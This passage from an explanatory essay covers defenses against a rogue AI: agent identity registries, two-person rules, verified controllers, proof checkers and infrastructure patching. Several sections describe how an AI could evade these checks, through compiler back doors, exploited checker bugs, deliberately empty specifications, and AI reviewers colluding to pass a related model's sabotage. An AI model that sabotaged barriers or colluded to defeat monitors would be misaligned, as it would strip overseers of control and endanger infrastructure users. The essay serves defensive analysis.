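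Arbel and colleagues would extend such checks to AI agents through a public registry. To buy something, an agent would present a digital signature, which the seller would check against the registry. The registry could also show that the agent may spend only up to $10,000 or until a certain date. Browsers already verify websites' identities in a similar way billions of times a day. A copy of an AI that escaped without such credentials would be what Arbel and colleagues call "effectively unbanked," and would have trouble buying computing power.

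Arbel and colleagues do not expect voluntary identity checks to be enough, because some sellers prefer not to know who their customers are. Even if each of 50 cloud providers had a 95% chance of turning away an unidentified AI, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would accept it is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%. Each additional seller makes an attack easier, because the AI needs only one. The law therefore has to cover nearly all sellers, including those abroad. Arbel and colleagues suggest making a seller that skips the check share liability for any resulting harm. This works because the seller, unlike the AI, has assets.

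DNA synthesis companies have fewer customers to check, and some already screen orders for known pathogens. Hendrycks and colleagues mention this screening as a model for AI companies. It can miss a harmful sequence that nobody has listed. Omohundro's proposed signature rule for DNA synthesizers would catch such a sequence if the people who approve sequences recognized the danger. A law could also require a named human to take responsibility for each order. This would restore some deterrence even if that person had no money, because a court could imprison them.

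Hendrycks and colleagues list validating customers' identities among the problems that need constant adaptation, since attackers respond to each fix. An AI could use a stolen identity, pay someone to sign, or avoid sellers altogether by breaking into other people's computers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not need a bank account, because they ran on computing power that OpenAI provided. Identity checks are more useful against a rogue AI that has to buy equipment, hire people or order biological materials.

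### Two-person rules

Institutions can also require two people to approve a dangerous action. In US missile launch centers, two officers must turn keys at the same time, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both. A computer program can't turn a metal key, so an AI would have to deceive or persuade both officers. Many banks require one employee to enter a large transfer and another to approve it.

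The rule is much weaker if both people act through the same computers. In 2016 hackers broke into the network of Bangladesh's central bank and obtained credentials that let them create, approve and send payment messages, so their requests looked properly approved to the payment system. They requested nearly $1 billion from the bank's account in New York and stole $81 million. One payment of $20 million failed because an intermediary bank noticed a misspelled name and asked about it.

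A rogue AI that controlled a company's network could do the same, or show each approver a false account of what the other had agreed to. The two approvers therefore need separate devices and a way to confirm the request outside that network, such as meeting in person. Each should also check the facts independently. These precautions are practical only for rare actions, such as launching missiles, changing the rules on a pump controller or releasing a model's weights.

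## Whether the defenses stay independent when AI writes their code, specifications and audits

Two people who approve a new program for a pump controller can meet in person and check the facts separately, but an AI model may have written the program, along with the specification, proof and audit report they rely on. If that model shares blind spots with the AI monitor that watches for attacks, the controller may fail when the monitor does, even though no trained model runs inside the controller.

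### Where AI enters a verified controller

AI already writes most of the new code at some large developers. Google says AI generates 75% of its new code, and Anthropic says Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged in May 2026. These self-reported figures count everything from test scripts to security software, so they don't show how much of any particular barrier AI wrote. But companies that make pump controllers can buy similar coding tools.

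AI also works on the stages before and after the code. DeepMind's agents wrote most of the proof about Signal, and other agents translated the verified compiler CompCert into a new proof language. In 2025 Google reported that its AlphaEvolve agent had simplified a circuit for one of Google's AI chips. The table shows each stage for a verified pump controller.

| Stage | What an AI model can do | A check that needs no model | What the check can miss |
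|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Draft the rule that limits the pump's speed | People read the rule and try examples | A case nobody thought of |
| Code | Write the program | A proof that the program meets the specification | Anything the specification leaves out |
| Proof | Write every line | A proof checker | A bug in the checker |
| Compiler | Write or change the compiler | Rebuilding it with an unrelated compiler | A back door in source code that nobody reads |
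| Chip design | Write and simplify circuits | A proof about the circuit, and inspection of sample chips | A flaw outside the proof or in an uninspected chip |
| Configuration | Choose the settings | Comparison with a signed copy | A wrong setting that someone signed |
| Audit | Review all the other stages | Planting known flaws to see whether the auditor reports them | Flaws unlike the planted ones |

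Some defenses are older than language models. AES became a US standard in 2001, and researchers completed the first seL4 proof in 2009. AI can affect these defenses only through later changes, such as a new version of the code or a new compiler. Refusing every update would keep them independent of AI but would also leave known flaws unfixed.

### The 10% example with a shared builder

In the earlier example, a monitor and the barrier behind it each miss 10% of a rogue AI's attempts, so 1% get past both if the failures are independent. Now suppose that the models that miss an attack also helped to build the barrier, so the barrier fails in half of the cases that the monitor misses. The total becomes

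0.10 × 0.50 = 5%

The barrier's overall failure rate may not have changed. If it fails in half of the attempts that the monitor misses and in about 5.6% of the rest, it still fails 10% of the time. To find the overlap, a company would have to test the barrier on the attempts that the monitor missed, because testing the barrier alone would show the same 10%.

The figure of one half is an assumption, but the errors of models from one family can overlap that much. In Yang's test of AI judges, when one of the two Claude models missed a bad action, the other missed it about half the time. Those models were doing the same task. Writing a controller is quite different from judging commands, so the errors of a barrier and a monitor probably overlap less, though nobody seems to have measured this.

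This calculation covers only accidental mistakes. For example, one model might fail to handle negative speeds when it writes the controller, and a related model might fail to flag a request for −500. A model could also sabotage the barrier by adding a back door that opens for a secret input. A rogue AI that knew the input could get past the barrier every time, so the combined miss rate would rise to the monitor's miss rate of 10%.

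Sabotage is also much harder to find by testing than an accidental mistake. Random tests soon reveal a mistake that affects one input in a million. But if a back door responds only to one 64-bit number, a computer that tried a billion random numbers per second would have less than a 0.2% chance of finding it in a year. A proof that the code meets its specification on every input would rule out the back door, provided the specification forbids what the back door does.

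### A back door that the source code does not show

Ken Thompson's compiler attack, which Omohundro cited, gets past any proof about source code. Thompson explained the steps in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*:

1. The attacker changes a compiler's source code so that the compiler recognizes the program that checks login passwords and adds a second password that always works.
2. The attacker adds another change. When the compiler recognizes its own source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler it is producing.
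3. The attacker compiles this source code, installs the result and deletes both changes from the source.

The source code of the compiler and the login program is now clean, but every compiler built with the infected one inherits the back door. An AI that controlled a widely used compiler for a single release could put a back door in a pump controller's software in the same way.

The computer scientist David A. Wheeler worked out a way to detect such an attack, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose people have a suspect compiler, which built itself from its own source code, and a second compiler with a different origin:

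1. They use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. The result contains different machine instructions from the suspect, because the second compiler translates differently, but it should behave as the source code describes.
2. They use this new compiler to translate the same source code again.
3. They compare the result of step 2 with the suspect compiler. If the suspect is honest, the two files should be identical, because in both cases a compiler with the same behavior translated the same source code. If the suspect contains Thompson's back door, the files will differ.

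In his 2009 dissertation, Wheeler proved that the method works under stated assumptions and applied it to several compilers, including the widely used GCC. The second compiler may have other faults, but it must not contain the same trap. This condition is harder to meet if one AI model has worked on both compilers. A copy of a compiler from before such models existed would be a good choice.

Identical files show only that the compiler matches its source code. If the back door is in the source, both routes will reproduce it, so someone still has to read or verify the source.

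Reproducible builds let anyone rebuild a program and check that the result matches the published one. Two honest builds of the same program often differ because the compiler records the time or processes files in a different order, so developers must first remove these differences. If five organizations then rebuild the program on their own computers, they will detect an attacker who has taken over one build server, but not one who has infected the compiler that all five use.

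### The xz back door

In 2021 someone calling themselves Jia Tan began contributing improvements to xz, a free compression program included in most versions of Linux. Its maintainer was short of time, and several other accounts, probably fake, urged him to accept more help. By 2023 Jia Tan could publish new versions. The versions from February and March 2024 contained a back door that let the attacker run commands on some Linux systems through SSH, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. It responded only to the attacker's secret key, so nobody else could have triggered it by trying random inputs.

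Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered it about five weeks after the first of these versions appeared, before it had reached most stable versions of Linux. He found it while investigating why SSH logins on his machine took roughly half a second longer than usual.

Reproducible builds alone would not have caught the back door, because anyone who rebuilt xz from the published package would have reproduced the back door exactly. Comparing the package with the project's public source code would have revealed an altered build script. The malicious code itself was in the public source, but Jia Tan had hidden it in test files that looked like damaged archives.

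Jia Tan, the identity used in this attack, needed more than two years to gain enough trust to carry it out. An AI could run many identities at once and do good work under all of them. An AI that a company already uses to write its code would not have to wait, because it already has permission to make changes. Requiring a second person's approval would help, but Jia Tan's changes looked ordinary to the people who saw them.

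### A proof that nobody has read

A proof checker applies the same rules whoever wrote the proof, so checking can restore the independence that is lost when AI does the writing. The proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude is an extreme example. The hypothesis concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and the proof also covers a generalized version for related functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

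The proof has 17,374,215 lines in 175,187 files, according to Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026). At 200 lines an hour, one person would need more than 43 years of full-time work to read it, so nobody could have confirmed it quickly that way. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that even Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof's arguments.

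Instead, the mathematician Andrew Sutherland and others ran the proof through several checkers. Head Topics reports that nanoda, a checker written separately from Lean's official one, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and that another, con-leche, took about three minutes. Sutherland also found that the proof relied on only three axioms (statements accepted without proof), all standard in Lean. If an AI had added the Riemann Hypothesis as an extra axiom, the proof would have failed this test.

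Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes the joint statement from the Lean and Mathlib communities, which describes two further precautions. First, the checkers worked on an inert export of the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere with them. Second, two of the checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. Another checker has to confirm those formal proofs, so they reduce the need for trust but do not remove it. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that on November 22, the day after the statement, a rerun of the complete export through Lean's official checker was still in progress.

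None of these checks can establish whether the theorem is really the Riemann Hypothesis. People checked this by comparing it with an existing definition in Mathlib, Lean's public library of mathematics. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, had described the formal statement well before Alpöge and Claude started work. They had also used the same theory to prove an established theorem about prime numbers. That is evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly wrong definition would probably have made the proof fail.

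The specification was therefore short, public and written before anyone had a proof to promote. Few pump controllers have a specification like that. The proof may also become easier to read. *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026) reports that one team has compressed it to about 76,000 lines, which a person could read in about ten weeks at the same speed.

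### When the checker is wrong

A soundness bug lets a checker accept a false theorem. Lean's maintainers fixed several in 2026, and AI helped find or exploit some of them. According to Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin used GPT-5.6 Sol to help find one that was fixed on July 22. An attacker could exploit this bug only by running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, where simpler ways to cheat already existed.

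A more serious bug appeared three days later. Ramana Kumar published an apparent disproof of the Collatz conjecture that he had produced with AI assistance. The conjecture is that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you eventually reach 1. Both Lean's official checker and a week-old version of nanoda accepted the disproof, but it was false.

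The two checkers had unrelated bugs, according to a postmortem by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, quoted in skybrian-links' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*. The official checker failed to examine one part of certain definitions. Nanoda examined that part but did not verify a name inside another kind of expression. The false proof put an expression with a wrong name in the part the official checker skipped. Statistical independence is a weak defense against an adversary because, as happened here, a proof can be designed to exploit two separate flaws at once.

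The second checker still helped, because the false proof needed a flaw in each checker. Nanoda's developer had fixed its flaw a week before Lean's bug was reported, so anyone using the latest nanoda would have caught the error. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the model had read the report about nanoda. A rogue AI could use public bug reports to attack users who have not updated.

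A third checker, lean4lean, would not have helped, because its developers had copied this part of its design from the official one. The Kernel Arena, a public test site run by Lean, shows similar overlaps. On November 28 it listed 36 entries, written in languages from Rust to COBOL. The official checker rejected all 97 invalid proofs in the test set, but six other entries accepted the same invalid proof, and some of those six appear to be versions of the same program. How independently the checkers were developed therefore matters more than how many of them accept a proof.

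Proof checkers can also rely on something outside themselves. In September the security company Trail of Bits produced a false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a result about whole numbers that mathematicians had already properly proved. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) explains that when asked for one character from an extremely distant position in a piece of text, Lean's logic gave an empty result, but its compiled code returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and in ordinary logic a contradiction can be used to prove any statement, including the theorem.

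This trick can be detected by listing the false proof's axioms, which include an extra one that makes Lean accept its compiler's results as correct. Sutherland checked the axioms of the Riemann proof and ruled out the same trick there. For a barrier such as the pump controller, a similar check could automatically reject any proof with unexpected axioms.

Other proof systems have had soundness bugs, including the long-established Isabelle, as Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* points out. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes how a misplaced check in an automatic solver could have invalidated proofs about cryptographic programs.

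The fixes were fast; Lean's developers had one ready for the Collatz bug an hour after they received the report. But they could respond only because someone reported it. A rogue AI that found a soundness bug could keep it secret and use it once, in a proof that looked routine. To make this harder, owners could keep the proofs of important barriers and recheck them whenever a new checker or a new version appears. If an old proof failed, they would know to look for a bug or sabotage.

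### Specifications that permit too much

Most barriers start without a specification, and AI is increasingly likely to write one. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, reports that the makers of AI verification tools hope to do in hours or days what takes experts years. But Metz also notes that someone must first define how the software should behave, and that software is much messier than mathematics.

AI has been unreliable at writing specifications. On Verina, a 2025 benchmark of 189 small programming tasks, the best model wrote specifications that were neither too loose nor too strict for only about half of the tasks. Newer models probably do better, but their remaining mistakes can be hard to see, because a proof checker accepts a valid proof even when the specification is too weak.

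A specification can even be empty. Suppose an AI writes this one for the pump controller:

If an authorized operator requests a speed, the result lies between 0 and 100.

Elsewhere in the file, the AI defines an authorized operator as someone on a list, but leaves the list empty. No request can meet the condition, so the statement is true of every program, including one that runs the pump at 10,000. The proof takes one line, and any proof checker would accept it. The empty list could be an honest mistake or deliberate sabotage.

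Rute (2025) warned Lean users about a similar problem, in which an AI makes a theorem trivially true by placing contradictory assumptions just before it, though he said such cases had been rare. *zksecurity launched a lean4 challenge to formally verify zk circuits* describes a contest to verify cryptographic circuits in Lean with as few resources as possible. One team may have taken over the leaderboard by making a condition false everywhere, but the author is unsure of the details.

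People can test for empty specifications without understanding the proof:

- They can demand an example that meets every condition. For the pump, the AI would have to name an authorized operator, and it could not.
- They can break the program on purpose and confirm that the proof fails, as DeepMind did when it put two old bugs back into a copy of Signal's code.
- They can use the definitions to derive something they already know. Sutherland tested whether the new proof also yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann Hypothesis.

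The tests are less likely to catch omissions. A specification that omits negative speeds is not empty, and breaking the program will expose the gap only if someone thinks to break how it handles negative speeds. If one model writes both the specification and the tests, it may omit the same case from both. It would be safer if the engineers who know the pump wrote the tests before seeing the specification.

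Reading specifications is manageable. At 200 lines an hour, one person would need 130 hours to read the 26,000 lines that people have to trust in the Signal proof, compared with about 16 years of full-time work for the 6.5 million lines of proof. But even a careful reader may not notice what a specification leaves out.

### When one model writes and another reviews

Companies also use AI to review code, and a reviewer can share the author's blind spots just as a monitor can. The overlap may be worse in code review because a model usually fixes the mistakes it notices before handing over its code. The remaining flaws are the ones it missed, and a related reviewer is especially likely to miss them too.

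Suppose 20 flaws remain in a program. A reviewer that catches 90% of flaws independently of the author would leave two. If half of the 20 come from misunderstandings that the reviewer shares with the author, and it catches 90% of the others, it would leave 11. The company might still believe the 90% figure if it tested the reviewer on flaws from human programmers, because that test would not reveal the shared misunderstandings.

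Hiring several auditors does not help much if they all use the same AI model. The buyer may get three signed audits that mostly report one model's findings. zkSecurity makes the same point about cryptography researchers, who may all miss the same attack if they search for weaknesses with the same AI tools.

Changing vendors may not fix this either, since Yang found no clear advantage in using judges from different companies. Different kinds of tools, such as proof checkers and the fuzzers that found the flaw in Lean's runtime, are more likely to help because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of the code. A company can also connect the finished controller to a real motor on a bench and request −500. This tests the compiler, chip and settings together, but only for the inputs that someone tries.

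A reviewer could also deliberately pass a related model's sabotage, and it might not need any message from the author to do so. If the two are copies of one model, the reviewer could consider where it would have hidden a back door and ignore whatever it found there. *AI Control* (Greenblatt, Shlegeris and colleagues, 2023) discusses mixing code with known back doors into the reviewer's work as a defense. A colluding reviewer has to report the planted back doors while passing the real ones, so it needs a way to tell them apart.

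If an AI reviewer cannot tell planted back doors from real ones, planting them is a quick way to test whether it is colluding with the AI that wrote the code. If the reviewer passes half of all back doors at random, to let some of its partner's through, the chance that it reports all of ten planted ones is 1 in 2¹⁰, or about 0.1%. But people may write back doors in a recognizably different style from an AI, and a reviewer that noticed the difference could report every planted one and still pass all the real ones. Planted back doors would look more like real ones if an AI wrote them under instruction, although that AI might hold back its best ideas.

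## How much critical infrastructure can be hardened, and how fast

Even a barrier that is fully independent of AI protects only the places where someone has installed it. Much critical infrastructure, meaning the systems that supply power, water, communications and other essential services, has weaker barriers than engineers know how to build. How fast owners could improve them depends on what has to change. A vendor can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day. Operational technology, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment such as pumps, breakers and valves, often stays in place for decades. Within months, a utility can teach its crews to run a substation by hand, but they have to keep practicing.

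### Finding flaws and fixing them

In April 2026 Anthropic began Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could repair their software before attackers had similar models. Anthropic also used the model to search more than 1,000 open-source projects. At the launch, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that over 99% of the flaws they had found were still unpatched.

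The table shows what happened to the open-source flaws afterwards. The May figures come from Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026). The November figures come from a later version of that dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
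| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6% | 12% |

Between those dates the projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, received about 21 reports a day and patched about three. Even if no new reports arrived, clearing the remaining 4,458 at that pace would take almost four years. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some reports are mistaken and some maintainers fix flaws without announcing them. But the search had also produced tens of thousands of possible flaws that nobody had yet checked.

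The speed of hardening is limited by how many people can check and patch flaws. In May Anthropic reported that a serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, and that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported. Some maintainers asked the company to send reports more slowly. Anthropic's security partners also need time to reproduce each flaw before reporting it, so the company now sends many findings unchecked to maintainers who agree to receive them. This speeds up disclosure but leaves the checking to maintainers, who were already overloaded.

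Critics doubt that the flaws are as serious as Anthropic suggested. Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) reports that, of the findings both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that by November Garrity had counted 1,654 duplicates among the 7,349 entries in Anthropic's public ledger. He also found only 217 marked as fixed, compared with 629 on the dashboard. The ledger withholds most details of a flaw until its disclosure period ends, which may explain part of the gap.

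The experience of curl, a program that transfers data for other software and has more than 20 billion installations, supports some of this criticism. In *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, lead developer Stenberg (2026) describes an Anthropic scan in May that reported five vulnerabilities. His team confirmed one, of low severity. According to his *curl on OSS-Scanner*, another Anthropic service reported 45 in November, and the team confirmed five, all minor. Another 36 were ordinary bugs.

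But other AI tools had already led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl before Mythos was run on the code. The project confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, and in October it brought a release forward to fix 22 of them, including one it rated high severity. The work exhausted the maintainers, and in July they refused all vulnerability reports for a month so that they could recover (Stenberg, *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, 2026).

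Firefox did much better because Mozilla employs the engineers who repair it. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* (2026) reports that Mozilla fixed 423 vulnerabilities in April, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. AI had found 271 of the 423. In November a single Firefox release still fixed almost 100. Companies that use AI on their own code can also move quickly. Anthropic's customers used a publicly available model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, without having to wait for volunteers in other organizations.

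### Getting the fixes installed

A fix protects a power company only after the company installs it, and the number of fixes has grown. A year ago Microsoft released about 100 a month. Harper's *AI Helps Microsoft Smash Patch Tuesday Record With 570 Security Fixes* reports 206 in June 2026 and 570 in July. The October total was more than 1,400, and Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports 1,093 for November.

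Installing all the patches at once is risky. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft just patched a record 1,400+ flaws* reports that Microsoft had to issue an emergency patch in September to repair what that month's updates broke. After an update in April, some Windows servers that managed logins could restart repeatedly, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Utilities test updates first because a control room, unlike an office, may not be able to tolerate a morning of such failures.

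Testing a patch takes longer than some attackers now need to exploit the flaw it fixes. Every patch reveals where the flaw was, because anyone can compare the old program with the new one. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google found at least one criminal operation in which AI turns a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. North American rules for the high-voltage grid give utilities 35 days to assess a patch, and another 35 to install it or write a plan for managing the risk. US federal agencies had three days to address a flaw in the login program OpenSSH when attackers began exploiting it in November.

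It isn't always obvious who can update a piece of software. Staff at a large US power infrastructure company found an outdated copy of curl's code library on their Windows computers and asked Stenberg's curl team to update it. The team couldn't, because another application had installed the copy and only that application's developer knew how to replace it safely. The company first had to find out which application it was.

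Owners can at least start with the flaws that attackers use. Krebs on Security quotes Chris Goettl of the software company Ivanti, who notes that about 95,000 vulnerabilities received official identifiers this year but only 217, or about one in 440, were added to the US government's list of those known to be exploited. The list leaves out attacks that nobody noticed, though, and reflects the habits of human attackers, who have limited time and reuse what works. OpenAI's cheap Linux exploits suggest that a rogue AI could use flaws that human criminals ignore.

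### Whether the flaws will run out

Carlini and colleagues expect that, after a difficult transition, AI will eventually help defenders more than attackers, as earlier automated testing tools did. This outcome is more likely if the number of flaws in programs is limited, so that defenders can find and fix them all.

There is some evidence that different searchers are finding the same bugs. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) quotes OpenSSH's developers, who have seen several cases in which AI tools found a bug and another researcher then found it independently. They now plan to release fixes more often, since an attacker might also find a bug while its fix waits for the next release.

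Ecologists use such overlaps to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them and count the marked ones in a second catch. The same method works for flaws. If one team finds 60 flaws in a program and another finds 50, of which 30 are the same, the estimated total is

60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100

Together the teams have found 80 flaws, so about 20 remain. But this estimate assumes that the searches are independent. If both teams use similar models, their findings will overlap heavily, and the estimate will be too low because it leaves out flaws that neither model can detect. A rogue AI with different abilities, or an attacker who knows the equipment, could still find those flaws.

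Developers also keep adding code. If a program gains ten flaws a month and its maintainers fix eight, the number of flaws rises no matter how good the maintainers are at finding them.

### Rewriting in memory-safe languages

Another approach is to write software in languages that prevent a whole class of flaws. In C and C++, which are used to write most operating systems, a program can read or write past the end of a list, or keep using memory after giving it up. An attacker can often use such a mistake to take control of the computer. Memory-safe languages such as Rust block these operations, either by rejecting the program when it is compiled or by stopping it while it runs.

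Google's Android system has the best-known record of reducing memory errors, which fell from 76% of its vulnerabilities in 2019 to less than 20% in 2025. Google achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages while leaving most of the old code alone. It reasoned that most flaws are in recent code, since people have had years to find the older ones. That argument is somewhat weaker now that Mythos has found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD and another in the video program FFmpeg that people and automated tools had missed for 16 years. Old code may therefore need rewriting too.

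AI has made rewriting software fast. Agents ported Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, to Rust in 11 days. They converted 535,496 lines, almost 49,000 a day, which is far more than anyone could review carefully. Nobody seems to have proved that the two versions behave alike, so confidence in the new one rests largely on tests. A proof of the kind Gekker and colleagues suggest would be better evidence, but such proofs are still rare for programs of that size.

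Two unofficial Rust versions of curl appeared in 2026. The developer of one claims to have spent $8,600, which is less than five cents for each of the original's 185,000 lines. Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, is unimpressed, since his team made more than 200 bug fixes while AI agents were writing the copies, and the copies lack them. He calculates that a memory-safe language would probably have prevented only 14 of the year's 81 vulnerabilities in curl, or 17%. Memory errors cause a much larger share of vulnerabilities in many other C programs, perhaps because curl's developers already restrict operations that often lead to such errors.

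Stenberg adds that the agents could copy curl because it has thousands of tests and excellent documentation, and because AI models have trained on its code for years. The software in a 15-year-old pump controller usually has none of these advantages, and its manufacturer may have lost the source code, so this software is harder for AI to rewrite than programs that already receive a lot of attention.

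Memory-safe languages also leave gaps, because programs that deal directly with hardware need some sections in which the usual checks are off. Mythos found a memory error in one such section of a virtual machine monitor, the software that keeps cloud customers' programs apart. Although the monitor was written in a memory-safe language, the error let a hostile program write into the host's memory. Mythos did not manage to turn this into a full takeover.

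### Equipment that lasts for decades

Owners replace office computers every few years, but the US standards agency NIST puts the typical life of industrial control components at 10 to 15 years, and many last longer. If equipment lasts 20 years and its ages are evenly spread, owners replace a twentieth of it each year. The table does the same calculation for other lifetimes.

| Typical life | Replaced in 2 years | In 5 years | In 10 years |
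|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years, such as an office computer | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 years, such as a pump controller | 13% | 33% | 67% |
| 20 years, such as a digital relay in a substation | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| 40 years, such as a large transformer | 5% | 13% | 25% |

These percentages are optimistic in one respect, because new equipment helps only if it is more secure than the old. If agreeing on a standard and starting production takes two years, then after five years owners will have replaced only 15% of devices that last 20 years with the more secure version.

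An attacker needs only one weak device. Suppose a substation has ten devices of random ages, each with a 20-year life, and their owner replaces each one when it wears out. After five years, each device has a one-in-four chance of having been replaced, so the chance that all ten are new is 0.25¹⁰, about one in a million. Replacing everything at a few important sites would protect those sites much sooner than replacing devices everywhere as they wear out.

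Existing equipment is also slow to update. A nuclear reactor typically stops for refueling every 18 to 24 months, and some of its control equipment can only be changed then. Water utilities have generally had no patching deadline like the one for the grid, and many have only a handful of employees. Once a manufacturer stops supporting a device, replacing it may be the only fix. In November the security company SonicWall told customers to replace one older generation of its firewalls immediately.

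Obscurity may give industrial equipment some protection. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (Schneier on Security), Bruce Schneier and David Lie point out that language models do best on material that resembles their training data, such as popular open-source programs. They expect Mythos to be worst at finding flaws in industrial control systems, medical devices and older embedded software. But they warn that an attacker who knows such a system well could supply the expertise the model lacks and use it for the reasoning. One reader replied that many of these systems are so poorly secured that attackers may not need a model as good as Mythos.

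The protection is weaker where industrial software is public. Anthropic's dashboard lists a serious memory flaw in open62541, an open-source library that factory machines use to exchange data. Secret code also makes AI less useful to defenders, because a utility can't use a model to check a controller's program if the manufacturer won't release it. A rogue AI, however, could steal the program from the manufacturer.

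Owners can protect a weak controller without replacing it by putting a data diode or a small verified gateway in front of it, or a mechanical safeguard behind it. This is much faster than waiting for the controller to wear out and then replacing it. A substation that receives commands from a distant control room needs the gateway, which can check each one.

### Two earlier efforts with deadlines

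The US government's move to quantum-resistant cryptography suggests how long an upgrade takes when everyone agrees on it. NIST published the main standards in 2024. According to MeriTalk, a government technology news site, a White House memo of June 2026 requires agencies to change how their most important systems establish secret keys by the end of 2030, and how they sign data by the end of 2031. The remaining systems have until 2035, 11 years after the standards appeared. In 2024 the White House estimated the cost for civilian agencies at about $7.1 billion.

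Reviewers responded to the new lattice attack by urging organizations to keep upgrading their cryptography, but the work is slow. Many applications and devices contain their own copy of the cryptographic code, so organizations have to find and update each one separately. Specialized equipment is especially hard to upgrade. The deadlines apply only to federal agencies, but companies and local governments own most American infrastructure.

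Organizations fixed the year-2000 problem faster. Many older programs stored years as two digits and would have read 2000 as 1900. Most of the work took place in the second half of the 1990s. The US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States alone, or nearly twice that in today's money. Few serious failures followed. Some countries that had spent much less also had few, so it is hard to know how much of the work was necessary.

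Programmers had several advantages then that defenders against a rogue AI lack:

- They knew exactly what the flaw was and could test a repair by setting a computer's clock forward.
- Everyone had the same deadline, which no manager could postpone.
- No attacker was looking for the programs they had missed.

Many Y2K programmers took a shortcut. They left the two-digit years in place and told the program to read, for example, 00 to 19 as 2000 to 2019, which postponed the problem for 20 years. A similar shortcut in security, such as a filter that blocks only the known version of an attack, could fail as soon as an attacker noticed it. On the other hand, programmers in the 1990s had no AI to search or rewrite their code. The Y2K effort is good evidence that society can repair a vast amount of software in about five years if it accepts the expense. It is weaker evidence about equipment, because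 most of the embedded chips that people had worried about did not need replacing.

### Running things by hand

On December 23, 2015, attackers took over the control computers of three Ukrainian electricity distributors. Operators watched their cursors move as the attackers opened circuit breakers at dozens of substations, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. The attackers also erased computers, disabled communication equipment at the substations and flooded a call center with calls so customers could not report outages.

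The companies restored power within about six hours. Crews drove to the substations, switched the equipment to local control and closed the breakers by hand, which the attackers could not prevent through the computers. The control systems took far longer to repair, and workers were still operating some breakers manually two months later.

This worked because the breakers had hand controls and the companies had enough people who knew how to use them. Suppose a utility has 300 unstaffed substations, and a crew needs an hour and a half to reach one and restore it. With 30 crews, the work takes 15 hours. If the utility has cut its staff to ten crews, it takes almost two days. Backup batteries at telephone towers can run out in that time, and the crews are harder to direct without phone service.

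Manual skills have survived in some places. In 2023 hackers disabled a controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and the water authority's staff ran the station by hand. When ransomware hit the aluminum producer Norsk Hydro in 2019, workers switched many plants to manual operation, and some retired employees who remembered the older methods came back to help. Fewer such people are available every year. US reliability rules require only two hours of restoration training every two years for crews with special tasks in restoring the high-voltage grid.

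Newer equipment may have no manual mode. A person can close a breaker by hand but can't run a solar inverter that way, because software has to match its output to the grid many times a second. A crew can only disconnect the inverter. As grids rely more on inverters and batteries, utilities will need enough power stations that can start and run without the compromised software.

A rogue AI could also send the crews false instructions, so they need printed diagrams, a radio system separate from the company's network, and a way to confirm who is calling. A utility could have these within a year at little cost. A drill in which staff run a plant by hand for a day takes more effort, but it is the only good way to find out that a handle has rusted or that the one person who knew the procedure has left.

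### What could be done in two, five and ten years

The table gives rough estimates for a country that started now and paid for the work as it did before 2000.

| Time | Software | Equipment | Procedures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | Faster fixes for programs with active developers | Gateways, diodes and mechanical safeguards at the most dangerous sites | Drills and separate radios at large utilities |
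| 5 years | Most new code in memory-safe languages, and proofs for small gateways | A quarter to a third of controllers replaced, and added barriers at most dangerous sites | Hand controls restored where owners had removed them |
| 10 years | Many of the old shared libraries rewritten or retired | Half to two-thirds of controllers replaced | Regular practice at small utilities too |

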